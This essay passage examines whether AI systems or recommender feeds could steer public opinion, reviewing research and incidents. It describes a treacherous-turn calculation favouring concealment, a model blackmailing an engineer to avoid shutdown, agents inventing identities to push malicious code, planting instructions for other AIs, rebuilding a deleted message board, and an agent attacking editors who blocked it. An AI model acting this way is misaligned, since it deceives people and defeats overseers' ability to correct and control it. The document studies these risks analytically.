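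They argue that fixes for similar problems don't carry over to recommenders. When a robot can interfere with the sensor that measures its reward, engineers can try to protect the sensor. But a recommender can't do its job of showing people things without affecting them, so there is no equivalent part to seal off.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors proposed a way for designers to reduce manipulation by recommender systems. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They compared the predicted change with a "safe" one, such as how the same users' preferences would change without the recommender's influence, and penalised the recommender for deviating from it. In simulation, the penalised systems avoided manipulative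 strategies and still kept users engaged. Choosing the safe baseline is hard because no one has observed what a feed's regular users would have been like without it.

All three papers established that unintended steering is possible. Their simulated users changed in the ways the researchers had programmed, so the results show what a learner will do with a susceptible population, but not whether real users are as susceptible. The field has since moved toward chatbots and experiments on real feeds.

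In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned manipulative behaviour even when only about 2 per cent of the users rewarded it. They behaved acceptably with everyone else, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. A similar pressure affected a real product, ChatGPT, when hundreds of millions of people were using it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. No one has shown that anybody at the company wanted ChatGPT to flatter users, and nothing suggests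 that the model had a purpose of its own in doing so.

### Experiments on real feeds

The undirected explanation can account for a case like the water scare only if ranking software favours some kinds of post over others and this changes what readers think. Experiments have tested both conditions.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for several hundred users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said they didn't prefer the political posts it had picked. The software had therefore learned something about what people react to, which differed from what they said they wanted.

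The clearest evidence of the effect on readers comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), by Piccardi and colleagues. Outside researchers had mostly needed a platform's permission to alter its feed, but Piccardi's team wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's X feed as it loaded, used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down. The team registered its plans in advance and ran the experiment with 1,256 people over ten days of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the opposing party, from 0 to 100. Those who saw less of the hostile material became warmer by a little over two points, and those who saw more became colder by about as much. The team detected no difference in the effect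 between Democrats and Republicans.

A change of two points in a hundred is small, but so was the intervention, which reordered posts from one site for ten days. The study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The researchers also chose the direction of the change, so the study shows that the order of posts affects readers, but not that any platform's own ranking has this effect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on the platform's own ranking. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Because some participants had previously used the other feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

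Switching the algorithm on increased people's use of the site and moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also viewed the criminal investigations into Donald Trump more negatively. But the algorithm had no significant effect on which party people said they belonged to, or on how warmly they felt toward each side. Switching it off produced no comparable change in the other direction.

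The last of these null results is probably the most informative. The researchers found that the algorithm showed people more conservative material and fewer posts from traditional news outlets, and that people who saw this material began to follow conservative activists. Those who later switched to the chronological feed still followed those accounts and saw their posts. Removing the cause doesn't restore the earlier state in the worked example, where the change persists in the user's appetite, or on X, where some of it persisted in the list of accounts people followed.

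This may also help explain an older result that seemed to show that feed ranking does little. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. They moved some users to a chronological feed and left the rest on the algorithmic one. The chronological group spent much less time on the sites and saw considerably different content, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. All of these users had already been using the algorithmic feeds. If ranking has its main effect early and some of that effect lasts, switching it off for established users is a poor way to detect it. The result on X makes this explanation more likely but does not prove it, because the platforms,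 years and questions all differed.

Gauthier and colleagues can't tell us why X's algorithm leaned conservative. A formula that maximises engagement could have produced the tilt if conservative activists happened to write the posts that users reacted to most. But Elon Musk had owned the company since October 2022 and had strong political opinions, and he or his staff could have adjusted the ranking to suit them. The seven weeks of data fit both explanations. It would help to rank the same posts by predicted engagement alone. If the tilt still appeared, engagement would be enough to explain it without a deliberate adjustment.

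An engagement formula also cannot by itself explain a rise in water stories alone. If the feed in the invented case promoted the contamination story because fear holds attention, it should also have promoted frightening stories about food, vaccines or bridges to similar people in the same fortnight. If only water stories increased, there would have to be an additional cause, perhaps a real leak somewhere, one popular video or a planner.

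### Texts that get themselves copied

Ranking software filters media, and so do people when they decide what to copy. A chain letter with a warning of bad luck for anyone who breaks the chain survives because readers send it on, even though the letter has no aims. Many other chain letters once existed, and we still have the ones people copied.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez argues that something similar has happened with chatbot personas. A persona is the character a model plays in a conversation, with a name, a manner and favourite themes. Lopez collected public posts, many from Reddit, by people whose chatbots had begun to describe themselves as awakened and to write about spirals, recursion and a bond with the user. Most cases involved GPT-4o. Users published long texts that the chatbots had written, including manifestos for AI rights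 and "seeds", which other people could paste into a new conversation to bring out a similar persona.

A persona appears in one conversation, and its user posts a text. Someone else pastes the text into a chatbot, and a similar persona appears there. Personas differ in how strongly they move their users to post, and those that do it best leave the most copies. Over many rounds, this could produce characters that are very good at getting people to spread them, and that steer part of the internet toward AI rights, without any model planning it. Each user may have an ordinary reason to post, such as affection, curiosity or the hope of finding others with the same experience, so the process doesn't require users to be duped. Curren would call this an aggregate explanation, since he considers evolutionary explanations of social patterns just a special class of aggregate explanations.

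The evidence for the loop is much weaker than the evidence about feeds. Lopez worked from posts that people had chosen to publish. This sample leaves out personas whose users never posted anything, so it will make personas look good at spreading whether or not they are. Nobody has counted the conversations that produced a persona that didn't spread. Some of the users may have been playing a game or writing fiction, and a reader can't always tell which words came from the chatbot.

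Similarity between the personas is also poor evidence that one descended from another. They mostly came from the same model, and GPT-4o may have tended to talk about spirals and awakening when users asked about its inner life. Thousands of people could then have encountered much the same persona independently. Selection requires copying with variation, and the collected posts don't show how much copying happened.

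A fairly simple experiment could test which account is right. Researchers could paste published seeds and unshared texts of the same length and mood into new conversations on several models, then compare how often each brought out the persona. If the seeds did no better than the other texts on GPT-4o and had no effect on unrelated models, the common source would be the better explanation. Researchers could also check whether seeds that users had reposted many times worked better than seeds that had died out. Until someone runs these tests, Lopez's essay is best read as a plausible hypothesis with striking examples.

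### When the company knows

One objection is that somebody chose the measure. Engineers set the feed to maximise clicks or viewing time, managers approved it, and the company earned money from the result. The company may not have known at first that the measure favoured hostility. But companies study their products closely, and if one learns what its feed does and changes nothing, it seems too generous to say that nobody intends the effect.

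Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a well-documented case. The company began to favour posts that drew comments and re-shares, and said it wanted to encourage meaningful contact between friends. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, that the company's own researchers had found the new ranking rewarded outrage, and that political parties in Europe had told Facebook they were shifting toward negative messages to keep up. According to the newspaper, Mark Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes because he worried they would make people interact less.

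Nozick raised this difficulty but did not settle it. He asks what to say about an institution whose founders arrange people's incentives to produce a certain pattern, which is then "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". He raises the same doubt about existing markets, if people maintain them partly because they know what pattern the markets produce.

Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, argues that foreseeing an outcome doesn't make it intended. A doctor may give a treatment knowing that it will lead to the patient's death without meaning to kill the patient. So an invisible-hand explanation still holds if people knew what would result but didn't act for that reason. Her final account even allows people to act in order to help bring the outcome about, provided they see it as the sum of their separate actions and not as something they are doing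 together. For Curren, an invisible-hand explanation fails only if some person or group has the power to bring about the outcome, foresees it, and tries to bring it about. A company that wants clicks and tolerates hostility has the power and the foresight, but it isn't trying to make people hostile.

That is a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't settle who directs it. A campaigner with a thousand fake accounts directs the deceptions he expects from them, and it would be odd to hold Facebook to a lower standard. If a company knows that its ranking promotes hostile posts, and keeps the ranking expecting it to go on doing so, then promoting those posts is part of the company's plan.

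The objection succeeds only for the general pattern, and only after the company knew about it. Before then, the pattern existed without anyone having chosen it. Even afterwards, a manager who tolerates a feed full of scares has not decided that this fortnight's scare will be about water, or that a small news site in another country will pick it up. The company may be responsible for the general tendency even though nobody directed the water campaign. Because the company's knowledge matters, the right explanation of a feed can change on the day an internal study circulates, even if the code stays the same.

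The case is different again if an owner keeps a ranking because he likes where it pushes people. He then has the aim as well as the power and the foresight, so the steering is now intended, even if it may have started without anyone intending it. From outside, he can be hard to tell apart from an owner who only wants clicks, but the two should act differently when money and influence conflict. If engineers found a ranking that earned the same clicks without the hostility or the political tilt, a company that only wanted clicks would have no reason to refuse it.

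Knowing somebody's aim can also mislead in the opposite direction. Tieffenbach retells La Fontaine's fable of a father who tells his lazy sons that there is treasure buried in his land. They dig everywhere and find nothing, but the digging makes the soil so fertile that they grow rich. They wanted to be rich, but it didn't happen the way they had planned, so it would be wrong to say that they became rich intentionally. Similarly, suppose investigators discover that a foreign ministry ran hundreds of accounts to spread the scare about the water companies, but that these accounts, like the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, reached hardly anyone. Meanwhile the feed had been promoting frightened posts by ordinary residents. The public came to distrust its water, as the ministry wanted, but the ministry's accounts had little to do with it.

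## The view that an AI could hold a concealed aim and pursue it through media

Suppose the investigators of the water scare find no ministry and no forgotten program, and the feed does not favour frightening posts in general. The remaining explanation, which many people find hardest to believe, would be that an AI system was secretly working to make the public distrust the water companies, or pursuing another goal that this distrust would serve. The system wouldn't need any malice toward the companies or the residents. If it sought more computing capacity, for example, it might gain if residents stopped listening to water companies that had been objecting to new data centres.

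### How the argument runs

The argument starts with training, in which developers adjust a model until its outputs score well. They see the outputs and the scores, but can't directly see what the model is aiming at. For example, one customer-service model might work to solve customers' problems and another to get high ratings. The two behave alike as long as customers can tell whether their problem is solved, so training doesn't favour either. But a refund might take a month to arrive, and until then the customer can't tell whether it is coming. The second model then promises the refund whether or not anyone has ordered it. Its developers didn't choose that aim and couldn't see it in the scores.

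In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano worried that training could favor systems that seek influence, even if nobody intended it to. Such systems will tend to do well in training because doing well gets them deployed and trusted. Selection among recommenders similarly ends up agitating users, but a recommender needn't represent the change it causes, while a system with a concealed goal chooses its actions to bring about the outcome. Nobody knows which aims a language model is most likely to pick up in this way. One candidate is a bias toward whatever benefits AI systems, and a pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) included a small test for pro-AI bias in news.

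In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason for a system to hide an unwanted aim. A system whose aim differs from its developers' does better to behave well while they can still correct it, and to act on the aim only once they can't. He called this the "treacherous turn". Suppose that acting openly would gain the system 1 unit of whatever it seeks, while staying trusted preserves a later prospect worth 20 units. If acting openly carries a one-in-ten chance that the developers notice and retrain it, the expected loss is 2 units, so hiding is better. Acting openly is better only if that chance is below one in twenty.

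This calculation applies only to a system that gives weight to later outcomes, understands to some degree that people could retrain it, and can predict what they would object to. A system whose aims end with the current conversation would gain nothing by avoiding retraining. Developers also replace their models often, so a system that waited might be replaced before it could act, though this would matter less if its successors were likely to share its aim.

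The evidence that current models behave like this is mixed. The technology site TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal signals linked to "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" in Claude Mythos Preview, and that these didn't always show in the model's responses. Hiding an action from a user is a much smaller deception than hiding an aim for months, but it uses some of the same abilities.

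Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. Models that hid bad conduct from examiners should look better in the tests than in real use, but all six looked worse. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The study counts against the idea that models routinely put on good behaviour for examiners. It also suggests that a model which correctly guesses what examiners are looking for may be able to supply it, as a system with something to hide would need to do.

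The argument must also explain why such a system would try to influence people. Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Influence over people is plausibly another, because software depends on people to sign contracts, build things and leave it running. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that, in a fictional scenario Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The company had built the scenario to see what the model would do, and pressure on one engineer isn't a media campaign, but the result shows that a model can resort to influencing a person when that is the means available.

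Two early essays on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) and Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI Persuasion* (2021), focused on persuasion. Much of the danger they described doesn't require an AI with an aim. Kokotajlo's subtitle asks about an AI takeover "without AGI or agency", and Barnes set out to describe risks somewhat distinct from the usual story of a system that seeks power. Both essays give reasons to think that influence over beliefs would be valuable to whoever had it, but they give less support for the claim that an AI would want it for itself.

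Access is the easiest part of the argument to accept. People give agents browsers, email and accounts because agents aren't much use without them, and website operators usually can't tell whether a person or an agent filled in a form. Some current warnings go beyond access. According to Gulf News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to twelve months. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the same outlet that a system could arrange to run on hardware its developer doesn't control, after which "there's no one to turn you off". Both were talking mainly about hacking and infrastructure, and neither claimed that a system is already steering public opinion for its own ends.

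### A false tip to the police

Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a message about an unsolved murder through a public website. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had written it. The model falsely claimed, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The police system treated the false tip as spam, so it never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the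 police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* describes this as the first known case in which a rogue AI "appears to have tried" to give the authorities a bogus tip. The message shows little sign of the purpose that "tried" implies. The model asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty. The ban on entering personal data may explain the empty fields, but no detective could have followed up the tip. A system that wanted to mislead a murder inquiry would presumably have included a detail worth checking or a way to reply.

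The model was assigned to perform an example task, and it seems to have done so by writing the sort of thing people write in that kind of form. The tip wasn't a means to something else. It was false and could have wasted an investigator's time or worse, but a false statement doesn't have to come from a hidden aim. It also reached only one inbox. A process that works through random pages could send many false messages, but they would be about different things and wouldn't push in a common direction.

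In an earlier test at Anthropic, by contrast, the agent did have a reason to contact the authorities. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes Claudius, an agent that Anthropic and the safety firm Andon Labs had asked to run office vending machines. Claudius had closed its failing business and then noticed that it was still being charged a two-dollar fee. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* recounts that it drafted a report of financial crime to the FBI, but the report was never sent because the team screens outgoing messages. When the team told Claudius to carry on, it openly refused and told them why, insisting that the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

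The police tip supports the claim that agents can easily reach public institutions and may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the improper submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

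### An agent that Wikipedia blocked

TomWikiAssist, an agent that edited Wikipedia in March 2026, had much more room to choose what it did. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer at a financial firm, thought Wikipedia lacked some important material. He told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent picked its own subjects and made changes that no person had approved. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's blog: "Long Bets, Constitutional AI, Scalable Oversight. I chose them."

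The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and wrote about Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic devised. A model with no other guidance will probably pick subjects that were prominent in its training or in the notes its owner keeps for it, though a suspicious reader might see a model promoting its maker. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the Long Bets article a competent summary, and the published accounts don't describe any slant in what the agent wrote.

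The choice of subjects could still matter on a larger scale. If thousands of owners gave the same vague instruction to agents running on the same model, Wikipedia's coverage could drift toward the subjects that model tends to select. This drift would be undirected, since no person would have chosen it and no agent would be hiding anything. Researchers could look for it by giving one instruction to agents on several different models and comparing their choices of subject.

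Volunteer editors recognised the writing as machine-made on 6 March. When they raised this, the agent said on its user page that it was an AI, and they blocked it for running an unapproved bot. It later volunteered its operator's name. When an editor tried to disable it, it posted a complaint accusing that editor of incivility and harassment. The editors then removed its access to its talk page. On a blog and on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, it then described the editors as hostile. It conceded that the block was fair, but its blog post didn't mention the complaint.

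Readers saw only an agent that appeared to be publicly defending its own interests, but a person was also intervening. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports. The Wikipedian adds that an editor found signs of the operator changing the agent's code during the dispute.

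Gizmodo concludes that the bot was performing personhood at its owner's behest. That goes further than Jacobs did, since he wasn't sure he had made the suggestion, and none of these accounts has him suggesting the complaint against the editor. The blog falls between a directed operation and an unattended agent, and the complaint looks more like the latter. The aim wasn't secret in either case. The agent went well beyond a single target, working across several articles, a blog and a forum, but after the editors blocked it, its public argument was about its own treatment. Both the complaint and the blog could have followed from its job of editing Wikipedia, which the block had interrupted.

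### The AI Security Institute's runs

The tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 come closer to a concealed campaign, because one agent tried to influence real people for days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise. Of these, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

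Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the problem was less widespread than the count might suggest. This was the agent that invented supporters to get its malicious code past a real maintainer. It also sent messages and files to other real people to persuade them or their coding assistants to run harmful code. After the public challenge to its code, it considered returning under a new identity. It also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

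According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete the exercise. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. But those runs don't reveal a second aim, since an agent that takes the first promising route, regardless of whether it is allowed, would do the same.

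The agent's goal was hidden from the maintainer, in this report's sense of the term. He was dealing with people who didn't exist, and had no way to know that approving the code would help a machine pass a test. But AISI's staff had set that goal, and the records of the runs let them reconstruct afterwards what the agent had done and why. An agent that thoroughly deceives outsiders may still be pursuing exactly what its operators asked for, unlike a concealed-goal system, which pursues something they didn't ask for.

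It is also unclear whether the agent treated the maintainer as real. The technical report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that thinks everything is part of an exercise isn't trying to deceive a real person, although the person is still deceived. Anthropic later tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of a scenario in which Mythos 5 had caused trouble. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might hold back if they thought the people were real, but a model could also learn to write "this is simulated" before doing what it would have done anyway. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the environment really was simulated.

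The agents' targets included a software project, the people around it and other AI systems. The agents targeted each only because it might help them finish one exercise, and they did not try to change what the wider public believed.

### A means to a task and an aim of its own

| Step of the argument | Police tip | Wikipedia agent | AISI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives a system an aim nobody chose | No sign of one | Possibly a leaning toward certain subjects | No sign of one beyond the exercise |
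| The system hides its aim from those who oversee it | No | No | Hid its identity and purpose from outsiders, but staff had set the aim |
| Influencing people serves the aim | No | Perhaps, in seeking sympathy after the block | Yes, since it wanted a maintainer's approval |
| Access is cheap and widely granted | Yes | Yes | Yes, though AISI had opened it on purpose |

Sceptics can fairly point to the first row. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". A genie grants the wish as worded and ignores what the person meant. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a similar explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose, and these agents had the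 job of finding exploits. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. On this view, inventing identities was a subgoal that the agent pursued because it expected this to help with the task, rather than a hidden agenda.

The difference shows when a subgoal stops being useful. Suppose an agent told to sell water filters finds that rumours of contamination increase sales, and spreads them. Its owner then switches to selling umbrellas. If the agent spread the rumours only to sell filters, it will stop, because frightened residents don't buy more umbrellas. If it keeps posting about water and sells fewer umbrellas as a result, it now pursues distrust for its own sake. Investigators would first need to check the agent's files, though, since an old note reading "post about the water" would produce the same behaviour without any new aim. Nobody has reported such a test for any of the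 three incidents. In the AISI case, staff terminated every run within an hour of the alert, so nobody learned what the agent would have done after solving the exercise.

People who take concealed goals seriously can accept all of this and reply that a means can outlast the run in which it was useful. One of AISI's agents left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case had used an internal software system as a message board for weeks. After the company rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the board, the agents re-created it by another method. Each new agent still had an assigned task and a use for the board, so these means persisted because the tasks did. But the company had tried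 to remove the board and failed, and removing it would have been even harder if the company hadn't known about it.

Training can also make deception more common, even if engineers reward only success. Suppose deception succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts at some class of tasks and honest methods succeed in 40 per cent, and each round of training scales the share of each approach in proportion to its success rate. If deception starts in 1 per cent of attempts, it will appear in more than half after twelve rounds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, told Scientific American that several developers see similar behaviour and haven't managed to get rid of it, despite a financial incentive worth billions of dollars.

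The best evidence that learning to take shortcuts can lead a model to broader misbehaviour comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers trained an experimental model that knew some ways of cheating at coding tasks on real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other behaviour. This suggests that the other behaviour came less from the shortcuts themselves than from what the model learned about itself by taking forbidden ones.

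This supports the first step of the argument better than any of the three incidents, because the new behaviour wasn't a means to the coding tasks. But the model was experimental, and its makers had arranged for it to know about cheating. Anthropic (2026) has since run simulations on models from six developers to look for serious misconduct by agents, and cites the MJ Rathbun case as a warning sign from outside the laboratory. Because the researchers were looking for misconduct, their results show what models can do under some conditions but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

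A general habit of deception also isn't enough to produce the water scare. An agent that deceives whenever it helps will deceive software maintainers in one task and filter customers in another, and the effects on public opinion will point in many directions. Steering requires pushing in one direction across tasks, owners and months, so training has to leave the system with a fixed aim. The aim in the 2025 headline was to get reward. A system with that aim would have good reason to mislead the people and programs that grade it, but hardly any to care whether a country trusts its water companies, unless its grades came to depend on what the public believed. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings already meet a weak version of that condition. If a system had some other aim, nobody outside it could identify that aim from a list of its deceptions, which is why developers have started to audit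 models for hidden objectives.

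## Whether a goal can be established from behaviour or from inside the model

An auditor looking for a hidden goal needs to know what would count as finding one. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and a goal such as "make people distrust the water companies" isn't written out in any of them. Saying that a model has this goal is therefore a claim about how it behaves, how it works inside, or both.

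### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his description of it as treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts a thing from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Physics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. But for a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers.

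A common objection is that the stance also fits thermostats. We can correctly predict when the heating will come on by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is too cold. If that is all it takes to have a goal, finding one in an AI system means very little. Dennett accepted the example and called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because "switch on below 20 degrees" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees", so describing the thermostat as having a goal adds almost nothing.

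That reply works if we only want predictions, but it doesn't help much with the water case. "The feed wants people to be angry" may predict an engagement-driven feed very well, even if nothing in the feed represents anger as an aim. The same sentence would also predict a system that was secretly trying to make people angry, so the stance can't distinguish an undirected process from a system with a hidden goal.

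### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. In their terms, a device follows a rule that links what it has observed to what it does next. An agent usually picks the best action for some utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and makes mistakes at some rate. They start by giving the two descriptions equal probability. After observing some behaviour h, the probability that the system is an agent is

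P(agent | h) = M_g(h) / (M_g(h) + M_d(h))

M_g(h) is the probability of that behaviour averaged over many possible agents, and M_d(h) is the same average over many possible devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times more probable under the device description. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, still looked like an agent's, so the calculation can detect a goal even when a system pursues it inefficiently.

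The result depends on which goals the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues included four, one for each balloon. Anyone who applied the method to the water accounts would have to think of "distrust of the water companies" beforehand, because a goal that isn't on the list gets no weight. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could count as an agent that wants to stop the water.

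### Whether the system would act differently

Kenton and colleagues' own test is whether a system would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails because it would stay where it was even if the pipe were wider.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depended on where the cheese was. The mouse should also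 switch if the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides in the direction it didn't choose. An algorithm uses the results of many such changes to identify which parts of the system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of systems that learn by trial and error, in which the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

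The test can also show that a safeguard doesn't work. To stop recommenders from changing their users, other researchers had proposed rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, any change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore what the recommender learns to show. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the recommender would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

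### The test applied to a feed that promotes outrage

Suppose a feed promotes outraged posts because they get clicks, and engineers change the formula so that clicks on those posts no longer count. If they leave the trained ranking software alone, it will keep promoting outrage, because nothing in it has changed. If they retrain it under the new formula, it should learn to promote something else. The feed therefore passes the test only when its training process is included. Even then, the goal identified is getting clicks that count, rather than promoting outrage, because the feed stops promoting outrage when those clicks no longer count.

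In a real case, somebody or something may also be supplying the outraged posts to influence what people believe. The four explanations then lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Formula changed, ranking not retrained | Formula changed, ranking retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Directed operation | The posts spread as before, and the people behind them carry on | The posts lose reach, and the people look for another way to the same result, such as calmer posts with the same message |
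| Unattended agent | The posts spread as before, and the agent carries on with its task | An agent told to get attention turns to whatever now gets it; one told only to post about water keeps doing so with less reach |
| Undirected process | The feed keeps promoting outrage | Outrage fades, perhaps slowly, and nothing works to bring its effects back |
| Concealed-goal system | The posts spread as before, and the AI carries on | The AI finds another way to the same effect on opinion, though no person asked for that effect |

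All four look the same without retraining. If the test includes retraining, it can show whether something is pursuing the effect on opinion, but not whether a ministry or an AI is doing so, because either would look for another route. To tell them apart, investigators would need a copy of the AI system that its operators couldn't see or alter. They could then block the usual route and check whether the copy found a way around it.

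The line between a frozen system and one that adapts is also less clear for language-model agents. An agent can read in its prompt that yesterday's posts did badly and change its approach today, without anyone retraining the model. If the ranking software itself has the concealed aim, retraining might remove the aim or teach the software to pursue it less visibly. An effect on opinion that survives retraining is fairly good evidence of an aim, but an effect that disappears is harder to interpret.

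### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, they start with a suspected utility function U. For each level of success at U that a system could reach, they construct the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices:

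MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π* ranges over the constructed policies. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system does, and Σ_D sums over all its decisions.

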